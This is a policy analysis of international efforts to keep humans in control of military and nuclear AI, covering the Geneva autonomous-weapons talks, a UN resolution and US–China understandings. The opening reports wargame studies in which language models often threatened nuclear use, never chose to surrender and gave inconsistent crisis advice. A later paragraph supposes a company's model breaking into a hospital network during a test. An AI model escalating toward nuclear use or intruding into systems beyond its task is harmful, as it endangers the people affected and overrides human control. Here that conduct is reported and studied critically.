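In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, as Jensen and colleagues point out, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. It is harder to defend advice that changes when the same question is repeated, especially in a crisis with time to ask only once. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for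 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides declared what they intended to do, then chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the declaration. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets near the fighting. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum.

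GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is worrying because incoming missiles also impose a deadline. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of time from that of the story.

The two studies counted nuclear use differently. Payne's 95% is the share of games, each up to forty turns long, in which either side used a tactical weapon at least once. The figure of under 2% from Jensen and colleagues is the share of individual answers to single questions that chose nuclear use. Payne's models were also playing to win a game between fictional countries, and their instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of the recklessness may have been role-play. The models in the Jensen study had to pick from a fixed list and couldn't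 ask for more information or consult an ally. Neither study gave the same scenarios to human experts for comparison.

For these reasons, the percentages are a poor guide to how often AI would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. There is better evidence that a model's advice can depend on details of the question, or on chance. The Lima wording would forbid the arrangement in Payne's games, where models made the decisions, but permit the one Jensen and colleagues tested, where models only made recommendations. Neither study examined how a human leader would respond to such a recommendation, so neither shows how strong automation bias would be.

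### The case for a narrow sentence

Biden and Xi could probably agree on the sentence because it left the other steps open. American commanders want AI for warning and analysis and would hardly have accepted a ban. China would have had to reveal much more about its command system to convince anyone that it was keeping a wider promise. Some uses of AI may make war less likely. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Saalman summarises, argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information about rivals they distrust. It also warned that the same technology could help the United States find China's mobile missiles, which would increase the pressure to strike first.

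Vaddi considers the Lima statement, which appeared as the same sentence in both countries' readouts, a win by the standards of US–China arms control, though he doesn't call it an agreement. Other nuclear powers have found the principle easy enough to accept. SIPRI (2025) reported that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they intended to keep human control over nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues counted seven in August 2026, including states that had said so only "in some form". Perry World House researchers think AI in the nuclear field may offer more room for agreement than other questions about either AI or nuclear weapons.

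A broader commitment could also have avoided a ban on AI in warning systems. The United States, Britain and France had already promised human involvement in the actions that inform a decision, and they could keep that promise while using AI for warning. The same promise from China would have been just as hard to verify, but it would have committed Beijing to keeping people involved in assessment, the step at which American officers caught the error in 1980.

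## UN talks on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear command

Diplomats at the United Nations have tried to write broader rules than the Lima sentence. In Geneva, the parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In New York, the General Assembly passed a resolution in December 2025 on AI in nuclear command, a subject much closer to what Biden and Xi discussed. Comparing Lima only with the Geneva talks would be a little unfair, because those talks involve far more states and a far larger subject, either of which could explain their slow progress.

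### Geneva from 2014 to September 2026

The CCW is a framework treaty with five protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have been hoping for a sixth protocol.

The talks produced a set of guiding principles in 2019. According to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, the parties agree that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, applies to autonomous weapons, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Neither principle required any state to give up a weapon. At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, the parties could agree only to acknowledge the principles and return the subject to a group of government experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*,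 a German news report, blamed this outcome on resistance from Russia, the United States and others. The American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text. Switzerland, also speaking for Germany, complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule.

In 2023 the parties asked the experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty, a declaration or something in between, and the experts were not to prejudge which.

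Delegations argued for three years, partly over how to describe the human role. Some wanted "meaningful human control", while others used the looser phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, reported that at a meeting in early 2026 one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and any system that allowed for neither kind of control. Some participants complained that the latest draft had lost earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The Dutch chair, whose mandate was about to end, urged delegations not to introduce new ideas.

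The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of its chair's later remarks to a preparatory meeting. AFP, in Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), said the text defined these weapons and was a first step towards treaty talks. Before the final session, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, including 66 parties to the CCW (just over half of all parties).

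The September text was not binding. It showed that 128 states, including Russia and the United States, could agree on wording about weapons that some of them were already using, as long as they did not have to decide the wording's legal force.

### The review conference of November 2026

In October the General Assembly's First Committee, in which all UN members debate disarmament, approved, by 163 votes to five, a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

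About three weeks later, the CCW's parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, from 16 November to early on 21 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The most detailed account of what happened next is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who followed the drafting through the week.

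| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
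| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The parties adopted the last version. It gives the government experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News.

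Russia and the United States both opposed a binding text, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Khaama Press, an Afghan news outlet, cites a Reuters report that names both countries and Israel as opponents. It is less certain who removed the word "negotiate". Løvold attributes the objection to Russia, whose chief delegate reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States, but his account of the last few hours describes only Russian objections, and his publisher, Lex International, favours a treaty. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni, told reporters only that "some delegations" had objected to the word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

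Most states at the conference wanted to go further and agree on a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted over 95 that spoke in favour of one, and Reuters put the number at around 100. A dozen wanted to finish it within a year. Pakistan had said on Tuesday that the conference's decision would determine the convention's credibility.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", even though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She stressed that the path to one was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. The talks did move forward, since the experts will now write the instrument itself rather than only formulate elements of one. But turning the result into a binding protocol will require another consensus decision, fourteen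 years after the talks began, and any state that objected in November could block it.

### How a large majority ended up with so little

Armies are already using some autonomous weapons. Reuters mentioned concerns about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Governments without such weapons can support a ban more easily than those that have them, because they would give up little.

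How much each government would lose depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. Many drones have a human operator who approves each strike, at least on paper, and outsiders often can't tell how much that person did in a particular attack. A broad definition would cover weapons that armies have come to rely on, while a narrow one might cover almost nothing in service. Delegations arguing about "predictability" or "meaningful human control" are therefore also arguing about whose weapons would stay legal. Even those who want a ban differ slightly on what it should cover. The Red Cross would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control.

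When decisions require consensus, the state that minds failure least has the strongest position. The experts' mandate was due to expire in 2026. If the parties had agreed on nothing in November, the talks might have lapsed and armies would have carried on as before, which presumably worried Russia less than it worried Austria or Brazil. So the majority gave up one phrase after another to save the process, including the most important ones, on legal force and prohibitions, because Russia and the United States objected to them.

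Russia had little reason to block what was left by 3:30 on Saturday morning. It has never asked for the talks to end. In 2025 its delegate told the First Committee that Russia welcomed the expert group's work, according to an automatic UN transcript. The CCW suits a reluctant state because the state can take part in the talks and still veto the result, whereas other members can outvote it in the General Assembly.

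The number of states may not fully explain this, but simple arithmetic suggests it could matter. If each state independently had a 99% chance of accepting a given draft, two states would both accept it 98% of the time, but all 128 would accept it only about 28% of the time.

The objections in Geneva weren't independent or random, though. The five states that voted no in October 2026 had all voted no on a similar resolution in December 2025, along with Burundi. Even if only the Russian and American delegations had taken part, Thoni still wouldn't have had a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. All 128 parties had agreed in September, when agreement required little of them. The value of the weapons to a few parties probably explains more of the November result than the number of parties does.

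The number of states involved did matter in smaller ways. A conference with 128 parties has more opportunities for procedural fights, and this one lost time on its first day when Russia blocked the agenda. Because of such disputes, the parties never carried out the formal review of the convention that the conference was named for. A large conference also includes states that want stronger commitments and would have been embarrassed by a one-sentence promise. No such states were in the room when Biden and Xi met in Lima, so nobody there objected that their sentence was too weak.

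The effect of a subject's breadth is harder to separate from that of its military value. In 1995, when the CCW had fewer parties, they agreed by consensus to a binding ban on blinding lasers, a narrow class of weapon that hardly any army had started to use. The Lima sentence was also narrow, and it gave up an option that neither government said it wanted. Autonomous weapons are a broad subject and have military value. None of these cases involves a narrow rule against something that armies badly want, so they can't show whether breadth or military value hinders a negotiation more. Lima also doesn't show that Washington and Beijing could agree on a broad military subject if they negotiated alone. The understanding that US officials say Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November, while delegates were still arguing in Geneva, is a closer test of that.

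The United States has also changed its position for reasons unrelated to the size of the conference. In 2023 the First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions, and the United Nations record does not list the United States among the opponents or abstainers. The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, after Trump had replaced Biden. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that the American delegation said the later text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The autonomous weapons resolutions also became more demanding over the same period. The first asked mainly for states' views and a report, while the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) urged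 the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". But the change of president probably explains more of the American shift than any change in the texts.

China's position is less clear. It abstained on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025 and was not among the five opponents in October 2026. The United States and China, which agreed in Lima, have voted differently on this subject at the UN.

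### The General Assembly on AI in nuclear command

Mexico and other states introduced a resolution on AI in nuclear command in the autumn of 2025. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained. Every state with nuclear weapons therefore either opposed the resolution or abstained, as RSIS (2026) pointed out.

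The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) takes note in its preamble of what China and the United States affirmed on 16 November 2024 and urges other states to make similar declarations. The United States nevertheless voted against the resolution, and China declined to support it.

Neither vote rejected human control. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on 31 October on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States, France said the three countries could not support the resolution because it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their broader 2022 promise to keep humans involved in informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. The second Trump administration was therefore still willing to endorse that promise nine months into its term. The three countries did not mention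 the Lima statement.

Their objection has some basis in the text. The resolution acknowledges that AI offers opportunities, but it lists only those related to disarmament, such as better verification. It doesn't mention that AI might help officers recognise a false alarm or give a president more time to decide, which is what American commanders want from the technology.

The text also asks for a good deal more than the Lima sentence:

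- It demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, whereas Biden and Xi referred only to the decision.
- It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies and doctrines that put this into practice and, where national security allows, to inform "relevant forums" about them.
- It presents all of this as a stopgap "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

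The resolution's wide scope doesn't explain the French, British and US votes well, since those governments had already promised human involvement in nearly as many steps. It could better explain China's abstention, because China has accepted only the narrower wording, and publishing a doctrine would require it to reveal more about its command system than it ever has. The disarmament language may have put off all four countries. In the same explanation of vote, France, Britain and the United States objected to how several other resolutions dealt with disarmament, though they didn't give that as a reason for their votes on this one.

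A government might also agree with the resolution's content but not want to accept a demand from the General Assembly. The resolution creates no legal duty, but by accepting it the nuclear powers would concede that states without nuclear weapons may tell them how to run their command systems. Those states could then demand more in the next resolution. Biden and Xi took no such risk in Lima, where each could limit the statement to what he was willing to accept.

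India is the clearest example of a state that supports the principle without supporting the text. It abstained in 2025, but on 19 October 2026 its delegate told a UN disarmament debate that India espouses "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). That principle has almost the same scope as the Lima sentence. A resolution that stated only this principle, without the demands on doctrine and disarmament, would better test whether nuclear powers object to the content or to the forum. Russia's response would be the most interesting, because Sullivan claimed that Moscow had resisted similar language in multilateral bodies.

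The nuclear case therefore suggests that who writes the text matters more than how many states are involved. States without nuclear weapons led the work on resolution 80/23, and they could ask for a lot because they would not have to carry it out. They needed only a majority, so they didn't have to weaken the text to make it acceptable to the nuclear powers, whereas the majority in Geneva weakened its text for Russia and the United States. The resolution sets out human control much more fully than the Lima statement, but no government that could put it into practice supports it.

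The Non-Proliferation Treaty seems a natural place to bring the two groups together, because its members include the five recognised nuclear powers and most of the states without nuclear weapons. Its review conferences also work by consensus. *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference ended in May without consensus, so members have no agreed final document from that meeting that could include a commitment on AI. A successful conference might have given China and Russia a chance to join the promise that Britain, France and the United States had presented at the previous review.

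### The case for the UN route

A nuclear war between the United States and China would kill people in countries that had no part in the Lima meeting. Those countries have a strong claim to be heard on how nuclear powers use AI, and the UN is the only place where nearly all of them have a vote. They have the same claim on autonomous weapons, which may spread to armed groups and poorer armies long before any treaty covers those forces. More than sixty UN members don't belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that were open to all states for the first time (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). In June 2026, governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI in general. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military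 Domain*, called it the first such gathering under UN auspices.

At the November conference, delegates did much of the drafting behind closed doors, and Stop Killer Robots complained that campaigners and observers were shut out of many discussions. In October 2026 the United States said that the UN was not the right place to debate military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, a report on the First Committee.

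The talks have also produced a text that diplomats can start from if they want to propose rules on autonomous weapons in 2027. It has been accepted by 128 states, including the military powers most likely to object. The General Assembly also quoted the Lima sentence in resolution 80/23, which put the bilateral statement on the record for all UN members and asked others to follow. India made its declaration less than a year later, although nothing suggests that the resolution prompted it.

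If the CCW stays blocked, supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had named the General Assembly as a possible forum, and a majority there could start negotiations over the objections of Russia and the United States. There are two precedents. In the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines wrote their own treaty and then put pressure on those that had stayed out. Stern judged in 2021 that this had largely worked, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and by late 2025 several members were reportedly planning to leave. The second precedent, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, had 74 parties in October 2025, none of them with nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States maintain that it doesn't change their legal obligations or help create customary law, the unwritten rules that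 bind states through their general practice.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably fall somewhere between the two. Its members would give up weapons that some of them could build, which is more than the members of the nuclear ban did. They could also refuse to sell parts or software to countries outside the treaty, and the treaty could make some uses of these weapons shameful enough to restrain countries that hadn't signed. But Russia, the United States and Israel would be free to stay out, and their weapons are among the main reasons for wanting a treaty.

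## The Trump–Xi understandings on AI in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The channel that American and Chinese officials opened in Geneva in 2024 had not survived the change of president in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. After the Beijing meeting, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to a new dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

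Officials held the first session in September, during trade talks in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) takes the news from a Commerce Ministry press conference that dealt mostly with tariffs and other trade business. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the relationship, had met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up the dialogue. White House and State Department officials had been in charge in Geneva. Trade negotiators can easily add AI to their agenda because they meet often. But neither Bessent nor He has authority over the military, and a dispute over tariffs or computer chips could delay the AI talks too.

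### The September texts

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet on the results late on the last evening, and China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes the AI passages from both. Each government announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The passages match almost word for word, so officials had probably agreed on them beforehand, as they had in Lima.

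The White House treated the dialogue as already established and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, the two sides agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in November 2026". "Next" makes sense if both governments counted the September session, although Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* described the November round as the inaugural one.

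They also disagreed about what to call the technology, with the Americans writing "Super Intelligence (SI)" and the Chinese writing "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's claim that the two sides had agreed to use the new term. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Beijing avoided contradicting Trump and kept its own term. Four days after the summit, Trump signed an executive order to replace the words "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order presented this as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence".

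The term "SI" could affect which incidents the understandings cover. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean AI that far surpasses people, and by that definition there might never have been an "SI incident." Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the American and Chinese texts cover the same incidents only as long as both governments use his definition.

At the White House, Xi called on both countries to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Trump, by contrast, had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi's phrase would apply to a company's chatbot as well as a missile force, but it does not specify any decision that a person must make.

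Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be before the channel was used, or what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an American company's model broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test. The company might not notice for days, and the US government might learn of it even later and then hesitate to admit it. Without an agreed deadline, the government could delay telling China indefinitely.

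Yeni Şafak reported that Bessent had suggested the talks cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". China welcomed the dialogue too, though Guo presented it as a step towards global governance in which the UN should have the central role.

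The September passages on AI do not mention military decisions, so a promise in November about who makes decisions in war would be new. The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders (an estimate from The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he put it differently, saying that "no major military operation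 should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes all three statements and reports that Bessent counted the agreement among the main achievements of the trip.

Trump was less specific than Bessent. At a White House press conference the same day, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and said that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quoted these remarks and Trump's statement to a Fox News reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump was more favorable to rules here than he had been in September. The quoted remarks support Bessent's claim that the two men discussed limits on AI, but they don't support the particular limit he described, because none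 of them concerned weapons or military decisions.

The Chinese readout doesn't contain it. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He did not mention military use, and Xinhua did not report that Trump agreed.

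China has not confirmed the military claim in any known statement, and no American text contains it. The agreement "was not included in any written statement released after the talks", according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Frudd's newspaper, The Epoch Times, asked the White House for more information but had received no answer by publication.

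The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is therefore one cabinet member's statement in a television interview. This is weaker evidence than the parallel readouts after Lima, which both contained the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. The leaders were able to agree on written text in Shenzhen. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported that they issued a joint declaration about nuclear war with Vladimir Putin on the same day.

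Perhaps Xi agreed in private to what Bessent described, and Beijing preferred not to publish it. Or perhaps Xi repeated his usual line about human control, and Bessent took it to cover the military. Xinhua's report is compatible with both. China had no obvious objection in principle to publishing such an agreement, because its white paper of November 2025 had already called for human control over "all relevant weapons systems". It was also willing to make joint statements about military AI with other countries. A week after Shenzhen, El Balad, an Egyptian news site relaying the South China Morning Post, reported one in which the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers supported international governance of military AI and a role for the UN. Beijing may not have wanted to give Washington a success three days after new American chip restrictions, but this is a guess.

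### How much the words cover

Even if Bessent reported the agreement accurately, it isn't clear what the two men agreed to, because the phrases he used to describe it differ in scope. The table shows how two of those phrases and the Lima sentence would apply to some hypothetical cases.

| What AI does without a person | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | No autonomy for "major military actions" | Lima sentence |
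|---|---|---|---|
| Reroutes supply trucks | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Shoots down a missile about to hit a ship | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Finds and attacks one tank | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Judges whether a missile warning is real | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
| Sends hundreds of drones against another country's air bases | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
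| Decides to launch a nuclear weapon | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Taken literally, the promise about "any military decisions" would require a person to take part in defending a ship even when there are only seconds to react, and probably no navy would accept that. Existing US policy on conventional force requires much less. The phrase about "major military actions" is much closer to what an army could accept, and American officials would probably fall back on it if pressed. Bessent's remark about launching an operation is weaker still, because a general could satisfy it by ordering an attack and leaving software to decide the targets, the timing and when to stop.

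Every version covers more than the Lima sentence because it includes conventional war, but it requires less of the person. Biden and Xi affirmed human "control" over a decision, while Bessent spoke of humans being "involved". An officer who clicks "accept" on a list of targets before he could have read it is still involved, and nothing Bessent said rules this out. For nuclear use, Shenzhen adds little to Lima unless "any military decisions" includes assessing a warning of attack.

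Nobody has said what makes an action major. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that the governments still have to decide which operations qualify and how much a person must do. A threshold based on size, such as the number of weapons or expected deaths, would be easy to state but would miss some of the most dangerous cases. One missile aimed at an early-warning radar is a small operation, but it could make the other side fear a nuclear attack. A thousand drones that each independently select and hit one truck would amount to a battle, but each strike would fall below the threshold.

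A threshold based on consequences would cover both cases in theory, but someone must predict them before the attack. If software makes that prediction, it also determines when a human is asked. A list of targets might work better. The two governments could agree that only a person may order an attack on nuclear forces, warning systems, satellites or the other country's territory. Commanders would know in advance when the rule applied, though the country under attack still couldn't tell whether a person had given the order.

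Human involvement would mean little unless a person knows what the system is about to do, has time to think about it and can refuse. For a drone attack, an officer might approve the area, the kinds of target and the duration, and keep the ability to recall the drones. Requiring approval for each strike would be stricter, but it depends on a radio link that the enemy will try to jam, which is one reason armies want drones that can operate without one.

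Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He thinks there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a conflict, and that people should "do this homework before paying a terrible price". Working through cases like those in the table would be a modest start.

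### What the two governments did that autumn

On 30 September, seven weeks before Shenzhen, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Frudd mentions the plan in his report on Bessent's interview. The plan is compatible with what Bessent described if the promise covers only "major" decisions, because humans could order every large operation and leave much of the rest to the command's drones. But if its weapons chose their own targets, the command would break a promise to involve humans in "any" military decision. Its rules on who may release such weapons, and for how long, would be better evidence of American intentions than its name.

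Congress could settle the American side of the question by law. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement, skills and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but neither has passed.

Liao told VOA that the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, has sought to use AI to speed up military decisions and act before its adversaries can. This doesn't contradict the understanding either, since faster staff work can leave the final decision to a person. Nor does the Chinese work on missile tracking and target recognition that Saalman described. But speed makes it harder for both countries to keep human involvement meaningful. Neither government is known to have changed a military programme because of Shenzhen.

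The sharpest dispute that month was about chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. According to Mint's report on the interview, Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

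Restricting chips does not conflict with the understanding, which covers how militaries use AI, not who may have it. Bessent made this argument on CNBC, saying the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for AI-based attacks. The two subjects may be logically separate, but the same officials handle both. Chinese negotiators who want looser chip restrictions have a reason to withhold cooperation on AI safety, and American negotiators have a reason to distrust what China tells them about an incident.

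### Whether the dialogue met in November

There is no public sign that officials held the November session. On 17 November, two days before the presidents met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due, and no announcement has come to light since. Beijing did announce meetings of other US–China bodies that month. The Board of Trade, which the two presidents had agreed on in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Its farm working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Commerce Ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

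The silence is only moderate evidence that nothing happened. Officials may have discussed AI quietly in another meeting, as they had in September, when the Commerce Ministry disclosed the first session in passing several days later. The administration could also count the Shenzhen meeting itself as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue and the fact sheet didn't specify who had to take part. But an hour between two presidents who also had trade to discuss would be a poor substitute for experts comparing ways to test models.

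The incident channel has a similar status. The two governments agreed in September to establish it, and Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that they were still setting it up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes found that no public statement named who would staff the channel or explained what would follow an alert. Neither government is known to have opened it, tested it or sent a warning through it. On 28 November TechRadar reported that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

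In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing mechanism. They argue from earlier US–China military talks that such contacts last when officials meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see some practical value in attending. The new dialogue did not yet have regular meetings or a narrow subject. Neither September text set a date after November, and Bessent's list of subjects ran from biological weapons to the testing of commercial models. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

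## Shared declarations about nuclear war and missile targeting

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the three presidents reaffirmed in a written declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as leaders of nuclear powers have done since 1985. In the 1990s some of those leaders also promised not to aim missiles at each other's countries. Like the Lima statement, these older declarations did not reduce any arsenal, and no government could check whether another was keeping its word. But enough time has passed to see what followed most of them.

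### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Ronald Reagan had already used the sentence in his State of the Union address in January 1984. In November 1985 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev put it in a joint statement after meeting in Geneva at the first US–Soviet summit in six years. In December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 1991 they signed START I, which was on course to cut their deployed strategic arsenals by 30 to 40 percent, according to Brookings' *Nuclear Arms Control at a Crossroads* (2000).

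The order of events doesn't show that the sentence led to these treaties. Negotiators had returned to nuclear talks in March 1985, eight months before the summit, and both leaders already wanted deep cuts. Their next summit, at Reykjavik in 1986, broke down over American plans for missile defence, even though both men had accepted the sentence. It plausibly made reductions easier to defend at home, since both leaders had said in public that nobody could win a nuclear war. To show that it helped, a historian would need evidence of motives that the treaties don't provide, such as a memoir or the minutes of a meeting in which an official gave the sentence as a reason for a decision.

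The second well-known use of the sentence came in June 2021, when Biden and Putin repeated it. Their officials then met three times to discuss strategic stability, which roughly means keeping either side from having a reason to strike first. In January 2022 all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty affirmed the sentence, as Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) recounts. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. Washington broke off the talks, and within days Putin publicly ordered his nuclear forces onto a higher alert.

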